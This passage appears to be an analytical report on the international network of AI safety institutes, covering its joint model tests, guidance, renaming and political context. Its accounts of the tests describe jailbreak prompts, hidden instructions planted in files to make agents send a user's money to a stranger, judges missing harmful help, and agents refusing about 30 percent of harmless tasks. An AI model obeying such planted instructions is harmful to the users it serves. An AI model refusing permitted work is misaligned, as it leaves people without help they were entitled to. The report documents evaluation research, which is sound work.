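The members qualified all four plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and they agreed to act only in line with their domestic mandates. The mission statement has no rules for admitting members, voting or leaving, and it creates no secretariat. The institutes did not promise to test any particular model or to act if a model tested badly.

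The US Departments of Commerce and State co-hosted the meeting, so a foreign ministry took part in the launch. According to a fact sheet on the launch from NIST (2024), the American standards agency, the US institute became the network's first chair. The members left governance details and the frequency of meetings for discussion in San Francisco. They also agreed that assessments of AI risk should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Few serious assessments would fail these criteria, and the members still had to work out how to apply them.

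Governments and philanthropies pledged "more than $11 million" for research on synthetic content, such as faked images and voices. That total appears to count only the first year of South Korea's pledge of $1.8 million a year for four years. With all four years included, the listed pledges come to about $16.7 million. Roughly $4 million of this came from private funders, and none of the pledged money was a budget for the network itself.

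At the same time, the United States announced a separate task force to test models for dangers to national security, including nuclear, biological and cyber risks. Its members were all American agencies, among them the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, so the most sensitive testing was national from the start.

### What members can do at home

Like the older networks, this one has no powers of its own, and its members differ a good deal in what they can legally require of AI companies. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025, the commerce secretary told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards.

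The British institute, now the AI Security Institute, works under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Donelan told Parliament in 2024 that its task was to examine, evaluate and test new types of AI, and she mentioned no power to make companies cooperate.

The European Union's member, the AI Office, is in a much stronger position because it belongs to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the act allows the Commission to demand information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, to evaluate the models and, from August 2026, to fine the companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office is therefore an exception among AI institutes, which generally only study and test. However, its powers come from European law, and other members cannot use them to obtain models.

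### A first test with three different results

American, British and Singaporean experts ran the network's first joint test in October and November 2024, shortly before the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, on three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. One contained school mathematics problems, another tested reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and the third covered 14 languages. The members knew that the first two were probably too easy to distinguish good models, but chose them anyway to learn how to test together.

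On the mathematics problems, Singapore's institute first reported a score of 89.9 percent, the British one 94.8 and the American one 96.4. The three then exchanged code and records of the model's answers. They traced the difference to how their software extracted the final answer and how long an answer it allowed, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

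The reading test produced a wider gap that was not a mistake. All scores combine precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Basic, no worked examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic, with four worked examples | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The Americans had spent extra time finding instructions that suited the test, so their score was closer to the model's best performance. An agreement on a threshold would therefore mean little without an agreement on method. If governments had agreed to require a score of 80, the same model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore.

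Only the American institute ran the language benchmark. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had written all its worked examples in English, so the test may have caused part of the gap. This gave the network a reason to involve native speakers in the next exercise.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore led the multilingual part of the second exercise, published in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested whether two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered them acceptably. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its rules.

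Human reviewers found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaking. However, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

The institutes also used a third model as an automatic judge and compared its verdicts with those of the human reviewers. The judge and the reviewers disagreed on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5 percent in six of the ten languages. The judge's most common error was missing harmful help that followed an opening warning.

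National differences affected the questions as well as the scoring. Canada's institute, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt about copying it no longer tested respect for intellectual property there. Such problems, the small number of reviewers and the single test run make the rankings of languages uncertain. The finding that human and automatic judges disagreed is more reliable because it appeared in so many languages.

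### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, concerned agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools to complete a task. The network published the results to accompany a meeting in Vancouver. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a third leader.

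In Singapore's part, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed by refusing. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent had to ignore that instruction and continue the job. The remaining tasks were ambiguous or risky in a way the user had not noticed.

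The average pass rates were about 46 percent for the larger model and 23 percent for the smaller one. These rates measure competence as well as safety, because an agent failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some tasks, if it could not operate its tools. When tested in English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. The tools were simulated, and a few agents identified the tools as such. One created a false identity as instructed while advising that such "simulations" be used responsibly.

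Two automatic judges performed worse in this exercise than the judge in the second exercise had, although the two exercises used different models and tasks. Depending on the language, the better judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent.

For the cybersecurity part, the British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office ran two downloadable models on 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, varying one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark made by far the largest difference, and most settings mattered little. Removing one of the agents' programming tools or rewording the instructions had no significant effect. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes.

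A weak agent cannot do much with a larger budget, which may explain why this result differs from the first exercise, in which small differences in method had large effects. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, warns that too low a limit could hide what a more capable model can do. The summary also says that model F was sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls randomness, whereas the full report says this of model E. The labels were presumably swapped in one of the two documents.

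### Who did the work

The ten members did not have equal roles in these exercises. The table combines the accounts by Vij and colleagues and by Seah and colleagues with a study of members' roles, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

| Member | Multilingual test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran cybersecurity tests |
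| Canada | Translated and reviewed Cantonese and Farsi | Translated, reviewed and analyzed results |
| European Union | Took part | Ran cybersecurity tests |
| France | Reviewed French | Contributed tasks and ran a variation |
| Japan | Ran its own tests in Japanese | Translated and reviewed results |
| Kenya | Reviewed Kiswahili | Wrote ten fraud tasks, translated and analyzed results |
| Singapore | Led and tested all ten languages | Led and ran the fraud and leakage tests |
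| South Korea | Reviewed Korean | Ran variations and analyzed results |
| United Kingdom | Took part | Led and ran cybersecurity tests |
| United States | Not listed as a participant | Did not take part |

Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each of the three exercises also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Kenya's part grew from reviewing answers to writing new tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. The automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Of these languages, only Kiswahili is widely spoken in a country with a member institute.

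Money alone does not explain the division, because Canada is rich and Kenya is not. The published records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. They also omit some of the influence countries had. For example, the United States did not take part in the agent test, but the cybersecurity part used software that CAISI had written.

Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no joint exercise published by the network after July 2025. Some members have continued to work together in pairs. The Korean and Singaporean institutes tested whether AI agents leak data during ordinary office work and reported the results in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

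### A name without "safety"

In early December 2025, the members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The membership stayed the same. Two of the founders had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The British institute had replaced it with "security", and the American one had become a center for standards and innovation.

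The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It argued that better measurement would build public trust and so help people adopt AI. The announcement uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name.

The change was smaller in practice than on paper. In 2024, the institutes had already described their first test as an exercise in method that was not meant to produce findings about safety. The two later exercises were also mainly about measurement, although they used harmful requests as material. But the mission statement had made testing part of a broader effort to reduce risks, while the new name refers only to testing.

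### Eight points of agreement

The discussions in San Diego led to a statement in February 2026, which UK AISI published as *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed on eight points. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report each evaluation separately. They should fit the test conditions to the test's purpose, check the quality of their results, state how uncertain those results are, and write headline findings that policymakers can understand. They should also consider different languages and cultures.

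Several of these points address problems the joint tests had exposed. Under the advice to fit the test to its purpose, for instance, the three institutes would have had to decide in advance whether the reading test should measure the model's best or ordinary performance. None of the eight points identifies a level of risk that would make a model unacceptable, or a step governments should take if a model reached it.

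The members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to test first when money and staff are short, how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, or how flexible a standard report form should be. They also had no agreed method for testing a complete AI system, which includes the tools and software around a model.

The American institute emphasized national interests more than the British account, which presents the discussions as a shared search for good methods. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI's participation is meant to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. NIST added that the emerging consensus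 reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including draft guidance on automated tests that it had recently opened for public comment.

NIST also credits CAISI, which had a different name then, with founding the network in November 2024. The leaders who met in Seoul had announced the plan for it six months earlier.

### The first guidance document

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026, at the time of another AI research conference, and completed their first guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* explains to third-party evaluators, organizations that test models they did not develop, how to choose a benchmark, design and run a test, and find errors in it. The members limited the guidance to existing tests that software can grade, partly because new evaluators will probably start with these.

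The guidance settles part of the disagreement over the reading test. Evaluators who compare models should always score the answers the same way, but they may give the models different instructions, because a prompt that suits one model may conceal what another can do. To find a model's best performance, they may adjust the prompt repeatedly if they record each change and its effect. They should also check automatic grading against human judgments on a representative sample, which is sensible given the results for Japanese and Telugu.

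Much of this builds on NIST AI 800-2, the American guidance on automated benchmark tests. The network's document takes its three principles for test design from that guidance: comparable results, test conditions that resemble real use, and controlled costs. It also refers readers to the guidance for more detail on several points. But the members wrote more specific advice for outside evaluators than NIST did, and used their own term, "capability elicitation", for what NIST calls performance optimization.

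The guidance leaves out much of what the network has worked on. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, which the second exercise included, or the particular difficulties of testing agents, the subject of the third. It also excludes studies of whether AI helps people carry out a task. The mission statement had given the interpretation of results as an example of the guidance members would develop, but the guidance does not cover that either, so two institutes could follow every recommendation, obtain the same score and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous.

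Some members worked on the open questions individually. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists a paper from Singapore on testing whole systems, one from France on setting priorities, and one from Canada on what evaluators should share. The members planned to write further guidance, particularly on agents.

Governments have kept making political statements about AI alongside this technical work. On November 10, 2026, the Dutch foreign ministry released the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), whose title again includes safety. Its participants call the risks of the most advanced models inherently global and argue that no state, company or international organization can manage all of them alone.

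## How well the theories explain the AI institutes' network

The AI institutes do different work from the regulators the theorists studied, so their network is a useful test of how widely the theories apply. The table compares each prediction with what happened in the network's first two years. "Met" means only that events fit the prediction, since a single case can't prove a general theory.

| Prediction | Theory | Result |
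|---|---|---|
| Officials look for foreign allies against rivals at home | Keohane and Nye | Untestable so far |
| Agencies start the network because they cannot enforce their laws alone | Slaughter | Not met |
| A leaders' statement comes first, and the agencies cite it | Manulak and Snidal | Met |
| Independent agencies dominate the founding meeting | Roger | Not met |
| Members exchange information and begin to align their methods | Slaughter | Met |
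| Members help one another enforce national law | Slaughter | Not met |
| Officials keep control of their work when politicians' priorities change | Roger | Untestable so far |
| Members use the strongest agencies' tools and guidance | Raustiala | Met |
| Members adopt those tools more often than similar non-members | Raustiala | Untestable so far |
| Membership grows, and faster as more agencies join | Raustiala | Not met |
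| Members can agree on common methods | Pierre-Hugues Verdier | Met |
| Members break agreements that are costly to keep | Pierre-Hugues Verdier | Untestable so far |

### Who built the network

The network's origin fits Manulak and Snidal's theory best. Leaders announced the plan in Seoul in May 2024. Six months later, the institutes wrote in their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) that they were "affirming and building on" the leaders' statement.

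Politicians had also created the institutes. According to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, the British one began as a task force that the government set up in April 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, got the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to promise to let it examine their most advanced models before release. The regulators Slaughter described had enforced national law for years before they looked abroad for help, whereas the British and American institutes were about a year old when the network began and had no law of their own to enforce.

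Officials still had room to shape the project. The Seoul statement listed possible steps without choosing among them, and the American hosts organized the launch as a "technical working meeting", according to NIST. Specialists may even have suggested the network to the leaders who authorized it, but the public record does not show whose idea it was.

Roger's theory does worse, because he expects informal bodies to come from independent agencies that want to keep politicians out. The American, British and EU members are not independent agencies, so their delegates score −1 on his scale. That score should make a formal organization more likely, but the members created an informal one. Roger's other explanation, that politicians lack the votes for a treaty, could apply to the United States, but only if its government would otherwise have wanted a treaty on testing AI.

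Keohane and Nye's prediction is harder to check, because officials who ask foreign colleagues for help against their own government rarely do so in public. The American institute did have good reason to value foreign support in 2025, when a new administration was deciding its future.

### Members without a regulator's powers

Most members can't compel a company to do anything, though the EU AI Office is the main exception. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the British institute relies on the goodwill of AI companies for access to their models, and that only legislation could change this.

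AI institutes can do less for one another than securities regulators can. A securities commission that wants bank records from abroad can offer to use its own subpoena power in return, while an AI institute can offer only expertise, staff time and whatever results it is free to share. Members have therefore exchanged information and begun to harmonize their test methods, but they have no joint enforcement. Slaughter's categories describe this work well. Her argument that reputation makes officials keep their promises is harder to test here, because the members have promised little.

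Some political leaders want more harmonization. On November 9, 2026, nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration, which the Dutch government published. They recognized that the network could help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to other countries. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository.

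If they do so, researchers could count how many institutes publish comparable results, a better measure of harmonization than a list of agreed principles. But among network members, only the leaders of Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed.

### Two readings of the new name

In December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. This could mean that governments were directing the institutes, or that the institutes' staff were protecting their work by choosing a less controversial name.

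The order of events supports the first reading. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) attributed the plan to remake the American institute to "the direction of President Trump". The network changed its name six months later. In 2026, NIST also removed "safety" from the name of a consortium it runs on AI guidelines and standards. According to The National (2026), NIST indicated it needed to reorient the group to carry out the president's AI action plan. Carvao (2025) interpreted the American institute's new name as a sign that the government now put innovation, speed and competitiveness ahead of long-term risks.

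The network's name change followed the two members with the most influence over its work, rather than a general trend among its members. The Canadian and Singaporean institutes still had "safety" in their names in July 2026, when UK AISI listed their latest papers.

On the other hand, the American institute kept much of its job. NIST (2025) reported that the institute would stay within the agency and serve as industry's main government contact for testing. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described this as a continuation of its core mission. The network also kept all ten members, and its exercises had been mainly about measurement even under the old name. If "safety" had become an awkward word in Washington, a neutral name may have made it easier for American officials to keep taking part.

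The evidence of political direction is strong for the American institute but only circumstantial for the network. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported that a draft document called the network's change a "re-focus", a word that fits both readings. Officials may also have chosen the name themselves because they knew what their governments would accept.

The members' later work is better evidence than the network's name. Their second joint exercise included attempts to break a model's safeguards, but their first guidance document left these out. This slightly favors the view that governments narrowed the agenda, though the members may have just started with the easiest tests. Their planned guidance on AI agents should be more informative, because it is hard to write about testing agents without discussing the harm they might do.

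### Whose tools the members use

Raustiala expected powerful agencies to spread their own methods, and a few members do supply most of the network's tools. In their 2024 pilot test, the institutes used two software platforms, Inspect from the British institute and Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). The 2025 cybersecurity tests used American software, and the 2026 guidance builds on the American document NIST AI 800-2.

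Britain may have the most influence over the network's daily work. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the British institute as the only well-resourced one and says it leads or co-leads many of the network's activities. At the July 2026 meeting in Seoul, members showed one another their tools, including a new engineering handbook from the British institute. These demonstrations resemble, on a smaller scale, the training that the SEC has offered foreign regulators.

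No member dominates the network as the SEC dominates securities regulation. The United States has the largest AI companies and an influential standards agency, Britain's institute has a larger staff and widely used software, and Singapore led the multilingual work. Raustiala's theory would therefore predict a mixture of methods, which is what the guidance contains.

Export also has milder consequences here than in finance. Copying American securities law changes what a country's citizens may do, while installing Inspect changes only how an institute runs a test. Exporters can still benefit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that if Inspect became the industry standard, British testing firms would have an advantage because they could hire people who already knew it.

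The network's contribution to this spread is unclear. Inspect is open source, so anyone can download it, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that both independent evaluators and several national institutes use it. To isolate the network's effect, researchers would have to compare its members with similar institutes outside it.

### Still ten members

All Tech Is Human lists India, Brazil, Israel and Germany among the countries in a second wave of AI institutes, and none of them is a separate member of the network. NIST called the founders "initial members" in 2024, which suggests that the founders expected others to join, but none have. By comparison, IOSCO's memorandum gained dozens of signatories in its first five years.

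Slow growth over only two years does not necessarily mean failure. The Basel Committee stayed small for decades while outsiders copied its standards. Outsiders can likewise read the AI institutes' guidance and download their software without joining, which weakens the network effects that Raustiala expected to attract members. By contrast, regulators must sign IOSCO's memorandum before they can use it to obtain evidence.

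The members may also prefer to keep the network small. They have not published admission rules, so outsiders can't tell whether other countries tried to join and failed or never tried.

### Three tasks and three problems

The institutes' possible tasks differ in how hard they are to do without a treaty.

| Task | Type of problem | What could go wrong | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on common test methods | Coordination | Each institute insists on its own method | Three joint exercises and one guidance document |
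| Share sensitive findings | Trust and leakage | A secret gets out, or companies stop cooperating | Mainly agreements between pairs of countries |
| Hold back unsafe systems | Enforcement | A country that waits loses business to one that does not | No joint commitment |

Agreeing on common methods is the easiest task, as Pierre-Hugues Verdier's theory predicts. Once two institutes score answers the same way, neither gains much by returning to its old method. The conflict over whose method to use is also milder than in accounting, because an institute can run a second program alongside its own, while a company has to pay accountants to prepare a second set of books. Companies also benefit, because they prefer facing one set of tests to ten.

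Agreement on methods also carries a risk. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) warns of a research "monoculture" in which everyone relies on the same approach. In the pilot test, for example, Singapore's institute found the error in its mathematics score because its result differed from those of the other two. If all three had used the same faulty program, they would have agreed on the wrong score.

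### What to share, and with whom

Thurnherr's main proposal is a test for sharing sensitive findings. Before sharing a useful finding, an institute would ask whether it contains a company's confidential information and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the institute should share the finding with the network. If either is yes, it should withhold the finding from the network but might still give it to a trusted ally. Unclear cases depend on national priorities.

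| Thurnherr's advice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for tests and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Early research, forecasts, detailed test methods, results for models already on the market |
| Keep from the wider network | Access to unreleased models and test results for them, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, model weights |

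Test results are sensitive partly because a good test can show people how to get dangerous help from a model. If an institute publishes its full method for testing whether a model will assist with cyberattacks, it may also be teaching readers how to get that assistance. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argued in a 2026 paper on what evaluators should share that they should be as open as possible but withhold details such as test questions about biological weapons.

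The risk of a leak also grows with the size of the group. Suppose each institute that receives a secret has a 2 percent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If nine institutes receive it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 percent. The benefit of sharing may not grow as fast, because one well-staffed partner can already check the result.

This helps explain why the most sensitive cooperation takes place between pairs of countries. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024. Britain and Canada both belong to the network, but in October 2026 they renewed a separate partnership. It covers information on the risks of the most advanced AI, coordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

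The network's published work closely fits Thurnherr's advice. All three joint exercises used models that anyone could download, and the guidance covers standards that she would share by default. But members may have had simpler reasons for these choices. Some have never run a model in a joint exercise, so early access to a secret one would be of little use to them. Members may also share more in private than they disclose.

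Thurnherr expects her advice to change if institutes gain the power to demand information, because they would then have less reason to fear that companies will stop cooperating. The EU AI Office already has such powers, so it could be the first member to test this. But information that a company is forced to hand over may be subject to strict secrecy rules, so the office might share less.

### Holding back unsafe systems

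The members have never agreed to delay or withhold a model, so Verdier's prediction that they would break such an agreement remains untested. Governments have made their own decisions about access. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

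In September, the White House asked the same two developers to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the companies restored access after 17 days.

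The US government cut off the British institute that coordinates the network. This broke no network agreement, because members had never promised one another access, and the network's rules gave Britain no remedy.

How this case bears on the theories depends on why the administration changed its mind. If American officials argued for their British colleagues, the case would support Slaughter's claim that working relationships restrain governments. If the prime minister settled the matter with the president, the case would be ordinary diplomacy. The American reviews may also simply have ended.

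### Cooperation with rivals, and China's absence

Although the United States and Britain are allies, they had trouble sharing models. Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical work even rivals could safely do together. They considered whether cooperation might speed up dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

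They saw less risk in researching verification and writing protocols. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The parties can limit the check to the claim itself, much as countries under the Open Skies Treaty let others fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols are shared rules of good practice, and they mostly record what everyone already knows.

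Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations are riskier. Evaluators try to get the best possible performance from a model, and their techniques can also make it more capable. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers now build that instruction into some products. Joint tests can also give a partner privileged access to the models and the testing software. Bucknall and colleagues do not reject such cooperation, since many tests, such as those for bias, reveal nothing secret.

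By this reasoning, the network's joint exercises would be harder to open to a rival than its guidance, which is a protocol. If the members wanted to work with China, they could start by inviting Chinese experts to comment on a draft. But Bucknall and colleagues assessed the risks by argument and example and did not try to measure the benefits, which may be small if a protocol is vague enough to be safe.

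China is not a member of the network. This does little harm to common test methods, because the ten members can compare results without China and can test a downloadable Chinese model, such as DeepSeek R1, without permission. China's absence probably makes it easier to share sensitive findings, because members have one less rival to worry about.

China's absence matters most for holding back unsafe systems. Even if all ten members kept a strict rule, their companies could lose business to Chinese developers that did not follow it. Members might accept that loss if a dangerous model would mainly harm their own citizens, as in Daniel Verdier's account of problems that hurt people at home as well as abroad. Otherwise each government would face pressure to relax the rule.

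China's absence also makes the network an easier test for the theories. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, expect the deepest cooperation on AI among allies and other like-minded countries, and describe dealings between the American and Chinese governments as tentative and narrow. They favor many overlapping networks over one central body, partly because different problems need different groups of countries. Agreement among friendly governments on how to score a benchmark is weak evidence that technical officials can cooperate when their governments are rivals.

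### Scientists, companies or leaders

A rival explanation, that the network is a community of scientists, accounts for much of its members' daily work but not for who belongs. Members call themselves "technical organisations", meet alongside research conferences and publish papers on open questions in measurement. But according to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. A network that followed scientific ties would probably include Chinese institutions, and this one does not. NIST's promise to promote American interests in the network is also hard to reconcile with a purely scientific body.

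Another explanation is that the institutes' dependence on AI companies determines what they can do. This explains why the joint exercises used downloadable models and why Britain's access is fragile. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the September dispute was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British institute. In the Paris Declaration, developers promised to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, which leaves them considerable discretion.

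But the September dispute began with a request from the White House. Britain's dependence on American companies is therefore partly dependence on the American government. The need for access explains why institutes stay on good terms with companies, but not why they formed a network with one another.

The remaining explanation is that political leaders direct the institutes, as Manulak and Snidal would expect. It accounts for the Seoul statement, the change to the American institute and the interruption of British access. A British proposal in November 2026 is a newer test.

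### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use it to seek a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On November 30 he gave more detail about the plan and called it the "Manchester Compact".

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims. People should be able to control AI and notice when it goes wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be confident that AI is used for good purposes and kept from people who would misuse it. The British institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami,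 and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries.

Burnham's government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This closely matches Manulak and Snidal's model and reverses the order in Slaughter's account, in which national law comes first.

The institute also influenced the prime minister. Burnham based his warning partly on conversations with the institute, which had written him a letter dated November 29 about the growing risks. The specialists who will draft the standards had therefore helped persuade him that he needed them. Manulak and Snidal allow for this, but it makes "leaders directing agencies" too simple a description.

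The proposal is weaker evidence about the network. Burnham gave the work to the British institute, and his office's announcement does not mention the network that Britain coordinates. The G20 also has different members, since it includes China but not Singapore, and Kenya takes part only through the African Union. If Britain writes the standards and governments then negotiate over them, the process will look more like traditional diplomacy than cooperation among institutes. Gadinis would expect such a process to depend more on political power than on expertise.

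The Compact is still a proposal, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China to support it. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went further, calling for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and raising the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). If governments create such a body by treaty and adopt the institutes' test methods, the network will have prepared the way for a treaty, as Raustiala said networks could.

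On the evidence so far, leaders' decisions best explain why the network exists and what its limits are, while scientific interests explain most of what its members do together. The members' dependence on companies mainly determines which models they can test.

### Evidence that would change the verdict

The British standards should provide some of the earliest new evidence. If they draw on the network's guidance and other institutes help revise them, leaders will be using the network to carry out their plans. If foreign ministries negotiate the text and other institutes have no part in it, the network will look less important than its founders hoped.

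If emails from before the Seoul summit showed that institute staff had planned the network and then asked leaders to announce it, Slaughter's theory would explain the network's origin better than Manulak and Snidal's. Records of the 2025 renaming could show whether an institute or a government first proposed dropping "safety" from the name.

New members would change the result on growth, especially if the network published its admission criteria and India or Brazil joined under them. China joining even a narrow project on verification would be much stronger evidence for the power of technical networks than another agreement among the ten founding members.

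If five or more members jointly tested an unreleased model, that would suggest that institutes can manage the risk of leaks in a larger group. Another attempt by a government to stop a company from sharing its models would also be informative, particularly if institute staff persuaded their own government to back down.

The hardest test would come if one institute found a serious danger in a model that a company in another member country was about to release. If that country's government delayed the release because of the finding, despite the cost to the company, the network would have achieved something that, according to Verdier's theory, regulators usually cannot achieve without a stronger institution.
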